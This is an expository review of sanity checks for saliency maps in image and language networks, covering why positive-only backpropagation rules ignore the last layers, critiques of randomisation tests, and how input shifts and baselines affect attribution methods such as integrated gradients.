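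| Product | First column | Second column | Cosine between the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| A² | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| A³ | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

A cosine of 1 means the columns point in the same direction. Suppose r = (1, 0) selects "cat" and r = (0, 1) selects "dog". The first column is then the cat map and the second is the dog map. After one layer the maps clearly rank the two pixels differently, but after three layers a viewer could hardly tell the maps apart.

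In the limit all columns are multiples of a single vector c. The product then has *rank one*, which means that it can be written as C = cγᵀ, and applying it to any r gives

Cr = (γ·r)c

Here γ·r is a single number, so the output can strengthen or weaken the whole map or reverse its sign, but it cannot move relevance from one pixel to another. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength. The vector c still depends on the image and the layers near it.

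Sixt and colleagues proved this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns were the same to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence because they mix only nearby positions. With 1 by 1 filters, which do not mix positions at all, the columns converge separately at each position.

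The tests used trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks and 200 ImageNet photographs. For the positive-only rules, maps for the correct class and for a random class had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. For gradient-based and other methods that do not converge, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, VGG-16's α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.000371 in total absolute value. The randomisation test divided the methods into the same two groups.

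In a more direct test, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors and propagated both back towards the image. For most modified backpropagation methods, the cosine similarity between the two signals rose to at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient times input in these networks. Even in a network of only six layers, the median cosine similarity for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

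Guided backpropagation also converged in this test, but the theorem does not cover it. The method sets negative signals to zero on the way back, so no fixed matrix describes its effect on a signal. The analysis by Nie and colleagues is the better explanation. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical while early layers were randomised, which supports the peer reviewer's suspicion about those pictures.

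### Why DeepLIFT escapes, and how far the remedies go

Negative numbers can prevent the columns from converging. For example, the columns of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) stay at right angles no matter how many times the matrix is multiplied by itself. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns negative relevance in one layer into positive relevance in the next, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they had predicted the effect of the change.

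Passing back a little negative relevance does not prevent convergence. LRP's α2β1 rule weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, and it still converged. The α5β4 rule converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

A common compromise uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones, so the map changes with the class. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) explain why the improvement is limited. The positive-only part produces a fixed pattern of fine detail, and the upper layers can only brighten or dim regions of it. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can adjust the map only on an 8 by 8 grid. Even this does not work well on ResNet-50, because the network averages over all positions before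 its last layer, so every position receives the same signal during the backward pass.

Arras and colleagues had found that α1β0 maps highlighted the right objects in CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them, and had suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. In response, Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question visibly changed the map, but asking for an explanation of a wrong answer did not.

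This happens because the network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects which units respond, and these responses determine the shares in Z. The answer enters only through r. A map can therefore mark the object the question is about without explaining why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere". If someone retrained only the final layers for a new task, the map would not show the change.

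The theory behind Deep Taylor Decomposition was supposed to rule out such failures. The method approximates each layer with a linear function around a chosen reference point, called a root point. In a ReLU network, this approximation is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf checked the root points in a small random network. With the γ-rule, only 38.7% had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary but not sufficient for being in the same region.

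They also proved that the theory reduces to a form of gradient times input if the root points stay constant within each region. If the root points can vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any map. The theory permits the positive-only rule but gives no reason to prefer it.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that maps ignoring the later layers can suffice when local, low-level features decide the prediction and the image contains little conflicting evidence. Their example is Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The failure tends to be harder to notice in photographs with a single main object, because a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class the network predicts.

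### Can one explanation cover both?

Guided backpropagation and the positive-only rules produce similar pictures, and Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that they work in the same way. Both remove negative terms from the backward pass. This makes the signal at each layer more like that layer's activations (its units' outputs), which in turn makes it match the activations of the layer below more closely. By the time the signal reaches the input, it resembles the image. Zheng and colleagues measure this resemblance by the cosine between map and image.

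Their proof for a network with one hidden layer requires only that the weights have mean zero and no preferred direction, not that they be normally distributed. They tested this on VGG-16. Weights drawn evenly from a ring gave about as close a match to the image as normally distributed weights. Drawing each weight evenly between −1 and 1, which favours diagonal directions, gave a much worse match.

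Zheng and colleagues also tried to distinguish their account from the rank-one argument, which they take to imply that no change to the top layers can alter the map. They deleted weights instead of randomising them as the usual test does, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, so the methods do respond to some changes in the top layers. The result is less convincing as an argument against the rank-one theorem, because deleting nearly all the weights can produce the zero and perpendicular columns that the theorem excludes.

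Nie and colleagues conclude that image recovery is in principle unrelated to the network's decision, but Zheng and colleagues argue that the maps show which information in the image the network uses. They say this is why such methods do well when researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels. Their pictures give this view some support. In a trained VGG-16, the lower layers lost the colour and the higher layers lost leaves and branches, while the edges of the bird remained.

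This information gets through the network's filters, but the last layers may not use it as evidence for the predicted class.

### Multiplying by the input

Integrated gradients and gradient times input do respond to the last layer's weights, so neither explanation above applies to them. The outline in their maps has a simpler origin, which a linear model f(x) = w·x makes visible. Its gradient is w everywhere, so SmoothGrad also returns w, and integrated gradients gives pixel i the attribution

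(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

Adebayo and colleagues print half this value because their integral contains a stray factor α. The full value is correct, since completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output. The error does not affect their argument, which depends on the pattern of the attributions and not their scale. If w is random, the gradient map is white noise, but the integrated gradients map is a noisy version of the image.

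A short calculation explains why such maps look alike but rank the pixels differently. Let u and v be two independent random gradients whose values are equally likely to be positive or negative, and multiply both by the same image x. The products xᵢuᵢ and xᵢvᵢ agree in sign only half the time, so on average their signed values are uncorrelated. Their absolute values share the factor |xᵢ|, and if u and v have the same distribution, the expected covariance across the image is

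(average of |u|)² × (variance of |x| over the pixels)

This is positive unless all pixels have the same absolute value. The more the absolute values vary, the more similar the two maps are, even though neither gradient contains any information about the image.

Besides integrated gradients, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and two gradient-based versions of SHAP without multiplying by the input, and the outline disappeared from those maps too. For a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, the integrated gradients maps showed the digit with the multiplication but looked random without it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modified version of gradient times input that also removes the digit's shape from the maps when the network is trained on randomised MNIST data.

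The multiplication has a purpose, however. It turns sensitivity into contribution, as in the example of the two investments, and dropping it also loses completeness. The mistake is to read the visible outline as something the network has learned.

### Edges from a random convolution

A convolution can produce edges in a saliency map even without multiplication by the input, as in the one-layer network of Adebayo and colleagues. Multiplying by the input makes the map also depend on the image's brightness. In the earlier row of eight pixels, the third to sixth had gradients of 0, 0, 2 and 1 and brightnesses of 1, 1, 5 and 5. Gradient times input gives them 0, 0, 10 and 5, so the map shows both the edge and its bright side.

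In this network, guided backpropagation produces the same map as the gradient. The output is the sum of the ReLU outputs, so every ReLU receives a signal of +1 on the backward pass, and guided backpropagation has no negative signals to discard. The edges in the map therefore come entirely from the filter and the ReLU.

With many filters and random outgoing weights, the signals have both signs and largely cancel. Nie and colleagues calculated that the gradient map of their random network is mostly noise, with only a faint statistical trace of the image. The one-layer result therefore does not directly apply to the plain gradient of a larger random network. Guided backpropagation still preserves the image in such a network because it discards the negative signals that would have cancelled it.

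## Are the randomisation tests themselves sound?

The failures of guided backpropagation and the positive-only rules have mathematical explanations, but the test that exposed them could still be poor. A method may fail because of how the experimenters compared the maps, which images they chose, or because randomisation left much of the network's behaviour in place. It may also pass only because its maps are noisy. Critics have raised all these objections since 2018, and some weaken the original results much more than others.

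### Shared zeros and missing signs

The earliest objection concerns integrated gradients on handwritten digits, where the maps of trained and random networks had a rank correlation of almost 1. Sundararajan and Taly attributed this to taking absolute values, which removes the scores' signs, and to the black background. Black pixels score 0 in both maps, so they rank lowest in both once the signs are removed.

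A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and completely unrelated, the rank correlation is about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

Two maps with nothing in common except the background would score 0.86 on this measure when half the pixels are zero. They would score 0.98, and so look almost identical, when 80% are zero, as in a typical MNIST image. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation using random vectors with as many entries as an MNIST image has pixels.

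They then recomputed the correlation for 50 images, using only the pixels that were not black. With absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, then stayed at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input. When they multiplied digits by random vectors, without any network, the average correlation between the products was 0.424.

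The pictures also changed when they showed positive and negative scores separately. As the randomisation went on, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative, and scores that had covered whole strokes broke up into fragments. The sum of the scores also kept falling, as completeness requires when the logit falls.

This objection succeeds for integrated gradients but doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which has no baseline that forces scores to zero. It also doesn't help someone who looks at the usual unsigned heatmap, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers still need to study how viewers read such maps. They claim only that the workshop experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

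### One object per picture

A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network has little else to respond to. If the random and trained networks' saliency maps both mark the digit, both maps may be right, so their similarity is not evidence against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that ImageNet photographs can have the same weakness, because many show a single centred object that determines the label.

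They express the argument as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice of model M (trained or random) and the resulting map S. The image and the model both influence the map. The task influences the model, because it determines what the trained network learned, and it also influences which images the experimenters test. This creates a "back-door path" between model and map, M ← T → X → S, which could distort the measured effect of the model. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to compare the two maps within each task and average over the tasks in which the image could occur:

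Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. If Λ(x) is not zero, the choice of model affects the map.

The graph is not quite convincing as a diagnosis of the 2018 experiments, because they used the same image for both models, which already blocks the back-door path. The formula is more useful as a reminder that the model's effect on the map can vary by task, and that the original experiments covered only one kind of task.

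Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should depend on a part of the image that a random network would not single out. For the first task, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to tell halved digits from whole ones. For the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

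Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks, and the plain gradient passed on those where the two were compared. On whole digits, the map from a network trained to spot halved digits was clearly different from a random network's map. On digits with added shapes, the map marked whichever object the network had learned to identify. On a pair of photographs that included an espresso, the fine-tuned network's map was positive only on the espresso, while the maps from a random network and a pretrained network without fine-tuning had positive scores on both photographs.

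These are individual pictures without similarity scores, but they are hard to dismiss because the tasks were designed so that the right answer is known. They refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but not the narrower finding that it ignores the last layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared complete networks, and the lower filters may have learned in training to remove the baboon before the signal reaches the last layers. To test the narrower finding, they would have had to keep the lower layers and randomise only the top ones, which is the step at which guided backpropagation failed in 2018.

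Yona and Greenfeld instead conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many methods now in use, because both methods pass it on well-chosen tasks.

### A second test that reverses the ranking

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between occlusion tests and randomisation tests. For the occlusion test, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest, one after another, with blurred copies. If the map is faithful, the network's score for the class should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomisation test.

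The conflict does not show which test is wrong. Blurring an object's outlines will probably lower the score for its class, and guided backpropagation draws outlines whether or not the last layers use them. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion makes partly implausible images and that the result depends on how one alters the regions. Tests of this kind can also give strange rankings. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) report that a random baseline did better than integrated gradients on VGG-16, with "selectivity" scores of 3.57 and 4.84. Selectivity measures how quickly the prediction drops as one removes the top-ranked features, and lower is better.

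Binder and colleagues later gave two reasons to distrust the randomisation test. Five of the six researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, as Sundararajan and Taly did with integrated gradients. But their case is mainly mathematical, and anyone can check it.

### Noisy maps score best

The first reason concerns SSIM. One of its two factors is

(2σ_ab + c₂) / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)

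where σ_ab is the covariance of two patches. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch means and no negative covariances, the expected SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero. It is then at most c₂ / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂). With variances of 1 and c₂ = 0.01, for example, a covariance of 0.5 makes the factor 0.50 and a covariance of 0 makes it 0.005. Independent noise has zero covariance, so it gets the best possible score in a test where low similarity counts as success. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference.

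This matters because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Whenever a small change to the image switches a ReLU on or off, the gradient jumps. A deep network has so many ReLUs that its gradients at two nearly identical images can be almost unrelated, an effect called *gradient shattering*. Gradient times input is noisy for the same reason. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad reduce the noise by averaging over many gradients, but they do not remove it.

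Binder and colleagues found a possible sign of shattering in their own results. They scaled every map so that its average squared score was 1. Two unrelated maps with a mean of zero then have a mean squared difference of 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients had differences close to 2 after randomisation. A method that depends strongly on the weights could produce this value, but so could a method whose maps are mostly noise.

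Randomising the network may itself add noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared error between the change in output that a map implies and the actual change. For integrated gradients on Inception, average infidelity rose from 2.8 with the trained network to 12.7 million after the third step of the cascade. Larger outputs may account for part of this increase, since the error is squared. But infidelity dropped significantly when the team replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, which suggests that jagged gradients also contributed.

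Because noise can make two maps less alike but not nearly identical, it undermines passes much more than failures. This objection therefore does not affect the failure of guided backpropagation, but it does make the gradient's near-zero correlations weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Random top layers leave much in place

The second reason concerns the network. A cascade starts at the top, so for most of the test the network has the form

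f(x) = g(φ(x))

where the lower part φ is still as trained and the upper part g is random. If φ does not respond to the lake in a photograph, then no choice of g can make the network respond to it. A correct map therefore leaves the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different seeds and made LRP maps. Features of a face and a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible, while the lake and the grass stayed mostly dark.

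Features to which φ responds strongly also tend to remain important, and their second theorem gives the odds. It considers a single unit in the first random layer, which multiplies each input from φ by a random weight with mean zero and adds up the results. Suppose n_s of the inputs are strong, n_w are weak, and every strong input is at least K times as large as any weak one. If the strong inputs have a positive total, the weak inputs have a larger total with a probability of at most

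1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K / √(n_w/n_s))

For K = 10 and sets of equal size, the bound is about 3%. It is much looser when weak inputs outnumber strong ones, at 25% with 100 weak inputs for every strong one. Binder and colleagues also estimated the bound from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, comparing the strongest 5 to 15% with the weakest 10 to 50%. The probabilities were rather low, and they were almost zero in two layers of ResNet-50 because at least half of the activations in those layers were close to zero.

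To extend the argument from activations to maps, inputs that contribute more to a unit must also get higher scores. Binder and colleagues prove that this holds for gradient times input, Shapley values and a common form of LRP. It does not hold for the plain gradient, which leaves out the size of the input. The theorem explains why some maps keep part of their structure after randomisation. Whether a good map should do so depends on whether the user wants to know how much each input contributes to the output or how sensitive the output is to changes in that input.

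Networks such as ResNet also have *skip connections*, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their old values and the LRP map barely changed. They found that the part of the map that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the part that came through the random weights was different but small. Because the network still behaved much as before, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

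This argument accounts for some of the similarity after randomisation, but not all of it. The skip-connection example randomises one interior layer, whereas a cascade starts with the layer that computes the logits. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) shows that this first step reduces the ImageNet accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to chance, about 0.1%. By the end of the cascade no trained φ remains, yet the guided backpropagation map still resembles the image. The argument is stronger for methods with moderate scores, because a rank correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 partway through a cascade may be what a faithful method should produce.

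### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test with two new versions. The smooth version deals with noise. It adds random noise gₙ to the image N times and averages the maps before comparing them:

ρ( (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ; f), (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ; f̂) )

Here E is the attribution method, f is the trained network, f̂ is the randomised one, and ρ is a similarity measure, for which they used SSIM. They found that the results stabilised at about N = 50. They also randomised from the bottom up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that no trained lower layers remain beneath random ones.

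Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad maps of the two networks much more alike and hardly affected guided backpropagation or positive-only LRP, as expected if noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. But the overall comparison changed little. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so roughly nine-tenths of it remained. The smooth version also evaluates a SmoothGrad-like average of each method, which differs slightly from the method people use. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise is arguably a property of a method and that removing it first may bias the result.

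The efficient version compares only two maps, e from the trained network and ê from a completely random one, and measures how much more complex the second is:

[H(ê) − H(e)] / H(e), where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy of the map's scores, which are sorted into 100 bins, and pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The idea is that a random network's output carries less information, so its map should look less orderly. If randomisation raises the entropy from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. A method that outputs pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0. The original test would give it a top score because its two maps have low similarity.

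By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 conclusion. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. Random attributions scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored even lower, so the rankings were not fully sensible.

The efficient version also has a flaw. It can miss changes in a map because entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved a map's only bright patch from the dog to the sky, the map would be completely different, but the result would still be 0.

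Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three tests are. A reliable test should give stable results under minor disturbances of the input or the network and react to severe ones, and a perfect test would score 1. They report results for four groups of attribution methods, which average out as follows:

| Dataset and network | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
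| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The original test ranked first in none of the 16 individual comparisons. The improvement over it is clear on MNIST, but on ImageNet the three tests perform almost equally.

The order of randomisation made a more visible difference than either repair. When Hedström and colleagues ran the original test from the bottom up, SSIM tended to fall faster and the differences between methods shrank, though their ranking changed only slightly. Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had barely responded when the top layers were randomised, did respond when the bottom layers were. This agrees with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the lower filters determine how much of the image gets through.

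### Transformers and language models

Researchers now apply the test to transformers, where the choice of similarity measure can still reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own map with each prediction. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which by itself would indicate a clear failure. However, their rank correlation was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the two-patch maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but rank the patches in opposite order.

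*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a test that avoids the top-down order by resetting ten randomly selected layers. However, ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one, which complicates the comparison of model sizes that the test was meant for. The test also used only 32 pet photographs and one random seed. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) keeps the top-down cascade and shows one example, in which a sea lion's shape disappears from the map before its edges do. The paper attributes this to the lower layers staying intact until late in the cascade, a point Binder and colleagues also make.

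Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded from their work with BERT that saliency maps of text respond more to randomisation than maps of images. Their use of different main measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, weakens this comparison. The median rank correlation after randomisation was near zero for both kinds of map. However, the objection about noise applies less to the text result, because infidelity stayed low throughout the cascade.

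The control has also prompted a debate about sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues compared trained models with random ones whose weight matrices had the same means and variances, and automatically written descriptions of the features scored similarly in both. However, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025) reports clearer differences on most of its measures. For example, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity were 94% accurate with a trained model and 84% with a random one, though the description scores again differed only slightly.

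In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and instead froze parts of the autoencoder, the tool used to interpret it, at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The similar results revealed a weakness in the quality scores, much as random maps did for SSIM.

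### A check for dependence, not a ranking

Binder and colleagues accept the test's premise that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They conclude that a similarity score can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but not which of two affected methods is better. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the checks as necessary but insufficient.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found statistically significant responses. The paper proposes using random networks as the null hypothesis, so that a finding about a trained network counts only if it differs clearly from what the same method finds in random ones. It considers this a weak requirement, because several incompatible explanations can fit the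 same network equally well.

A yes-or-no check of whether the map changes is a low bar for saliency maps too. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so every method passed, including guided backpropagation. The check is more informative when applied to the part of the network that matters for the task. For the choice between two classes, that part is the last layers, and guided backpropagation fails there. It also produces nearly identical maps for different classes, so the evidence for this failure does not come from randomisation alone.

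To rank the methods that respond to the last layers, researchers need networks for which they know the right answer, such as the one Yona and Greenfeld trained on pairs of photographs.

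## Does shifting or re-encoding the input change the map?

Randomising a network should change its maps. By the same logic, a change that doesn't affect what the network computes shouldn't affect the maps. Re-encoding an image is such a change, because the numbers that stand for black and white are only a convention. One programmer may write black as 0 and white as 1, while another writes black as −1 and white as 0, and a network can work equally well with either.

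*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed *input invariance* as a requirement for attribution methods. If someone transforms the input and the model fully compensates for the transformation, the map must stay the same.

### A shift that the network cancels

Suppose someone adds the same list of numbers m to every input, so that x₁ becomes x₂ = x₁ + m. A unit in the first layer used to compute z = w·x₁ + b₁. With a new bias, b₂ = b₁ − w·m, it computes

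w·x₂ + b₂ = w·x₁ + w·m + b₁ − w·m = z

Every first-layer unit has the same value as before, so all later layers and the logits are unchanged. The gradient is also unchanged, because the weights are the same and each ReLU is on or off as before.

A linear model with two pixels shows how shifting the input can change the map. Let the weights be w = (2, 1), the bias 0 and the input x = (0.5, 1). The output is 2, and gradient times input is (1, 1). A shift of (−1, −1) turns the input into (−0.5, 0), and the bias becomes 3 to compensate. The output is still −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 and the gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input is now (−1, 0). The map, which gave both pixels equal scores before the shift, now shows the first counting against the output and the second having no effect.

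For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the input value minus the baseline value. If the baseline shifts with the data, from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), the difference is still (0.5, 1) and the map is still (1, 1). If the baseline stays at (0, 0), the map becomes (−1, 0).

Checking completeness does not reveal the problem. The shifted network's output at (0, 0) is 3, so the scores should sum to 2 − 3 = −1, and they do. Both maps are correct, but each is for a difference from a different starting image. In the new encoding, (0, 0) is white instead of black, because it represents the image that used to be (1, 1).

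### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits encoded from 0 to 1. They made a second network for digits encoded from −1 to 0 by adjusting the biases to offset the shift, without further training. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues compared the two networks' saliency maps, then repeated the comparison with shifts that differed from pixel to pixel.

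| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | A picture added to every input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | same | same (follows from the derivation) |
| Gradient times input | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same | changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference (basic LRP) | changes | changes |
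| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | same | same |

The methods in the first row use only the weights and the pattern of active ReLUs, and the shift alters neither. Guided backpropagation passes this test even though it responds little to the last layers, because the two tests measure unrelated properties. Gradient times input fails because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input. A pure white stroke has the value 0 in the new encoding, so its score is 0 even if the network depends on it.

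Integrated gradients passes or fails depending on the baseline. The black baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the baseline shifted with the data.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans had developed with some of the same colleagues, estimate from the training data which input pattern drives each unit. For a linear unit with output y this pattern is

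a = cov[x, y] / (w·cov[x, y])

and the unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to w times a, pixel by pixel. Adding a constant to x does not change a covariance, so the method passes for any constant shift. The pass has a price, however. In a linear model the map has the same shape for every image, because the pixel values affect it only through the total output. In a deep network they also affect which ReLUs are active.

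In the experiment, applying SmoothGrad to a method never changed whether that method passed.

### Putting a chosen picture into the map

The added constant can be an image. Kindermans and colleagues first used a checkerboard, and its squares appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients. The black baseline no longer helped, because a uniform image cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

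They then computed a shift that would produce a particular map for one particular digit. If ŝ is the desired map, the shift is

m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

with the division done pixel by pixel. The shifted input is then ŝ divided by the gradient, and multiplying it by the gradient gives exactly ŝ. In the two-pixel model, an attacker who wants the map (0, 5) adds (−0.5, 4) to every input and sets the bias to −3. The output for the example is still 0 + 5 − 3 = 2, and gradient times input is (0, 5).

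Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as ŝ. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Without this limit, the map would have shown only the cat. Even with the limit, the maps from every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution showed a cat as the explanation for a handwritten digit.

Anyone who looked at that map would notice the cat. Kindermans and colleagues were more concerned about audio and language models, where people cannot check a map by eye. The trick also depends on the architecture. In their fully connected network, each first-layer unit has its own bias, which can cancel whatever the cat picture adds to that unit's input. A convolutional layer uses the same bias for a filter at every position, so it can cancel a uniform shift (except near padded borders) but not an added picture of a cat. With a convolutional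 network, an attacker would have to subtract the cat in an extra step before the first layer.

### Should the baseline move with the data?

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the method explains a prediction relative to a baseline. Asking why the network classifies an image as a 7 but not a black image is different from asking why it does so but not for a white image, and the answers may differ. Anyone who re-encodes the data therefore has to re-encode the baseline too.

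Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state an axiom called *affine scale invariance*. If a feature xᵢ is converted to cxᵢ + d, its baseline is converted the same way, and the model is adjusted to give the same output as before, the attributions must stay the same. In their example, the importance of temperature should not depend on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

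Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that integrated gradients satisfies the axiom. Conversion divides the slope by c and multiplies the distance from the baseline by c, so the two factors cancel, and d cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that, among methods that integrate along a path on which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry, which requires that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.

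By this standard the plain gradient no longer passes. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.9 per degree Celsius and by 0.7 per unit of some other feature. Converting the temperature to Fahrenheit reduces the first slope to 0.5, which reverses the ranking of the two features. The experiment on digits could not reveal this because it shifted the inputs without rescaling them.

Shifting the baseline along with the data fixes this for integrated gradients. Adding m to both the input x and the baseline x′ leaves their difference unchanged, (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, so the checkerboard and the cat both disappear from the map. This helps less with gradient times input and basic LRP, which have a built-in zero reference instead of a baseline that can be moved. The analyst also has to know what the preprocessing did in order to shift the baseline to match.

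Analysts can easily overlook this because software supplies a baseline when they do not. Captum is a widely used interpretability library, and its documentation page *Integrated Gradients* gives zero as the default. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) subtracts the average ImageNet colour from a photograph of a cat and divides by the standard deviation, then computes integrated gradients without specifying a baseline. Zero then means a flat brownish grey, while black is about −2.1 in the red channel. CoCalc's TensorFlow notebook *integrated gradients* sets the baseline to zero before preprocessing, so its baseline is black. Both examples use zero, but pixels of average colour always score 0 in the first and black pixels always score 0 in the second.

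The original result is therefore best read as a warning about unstated baselines. It does not show that integrated gradients misrepresents the network. But someone who sees only the heatmap can't tell which baseline the input was compared with, and that baseline may be a default that nobody deliberately chose.

### Which baseline to choose

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined how the usual black baseline affects saliency maps for Inception v4. The map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale because pixels equal to the baseline always score zero. A baseline of any other constant colour would hide a different part of the image.

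The problem can be more serious outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of zero, a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal.

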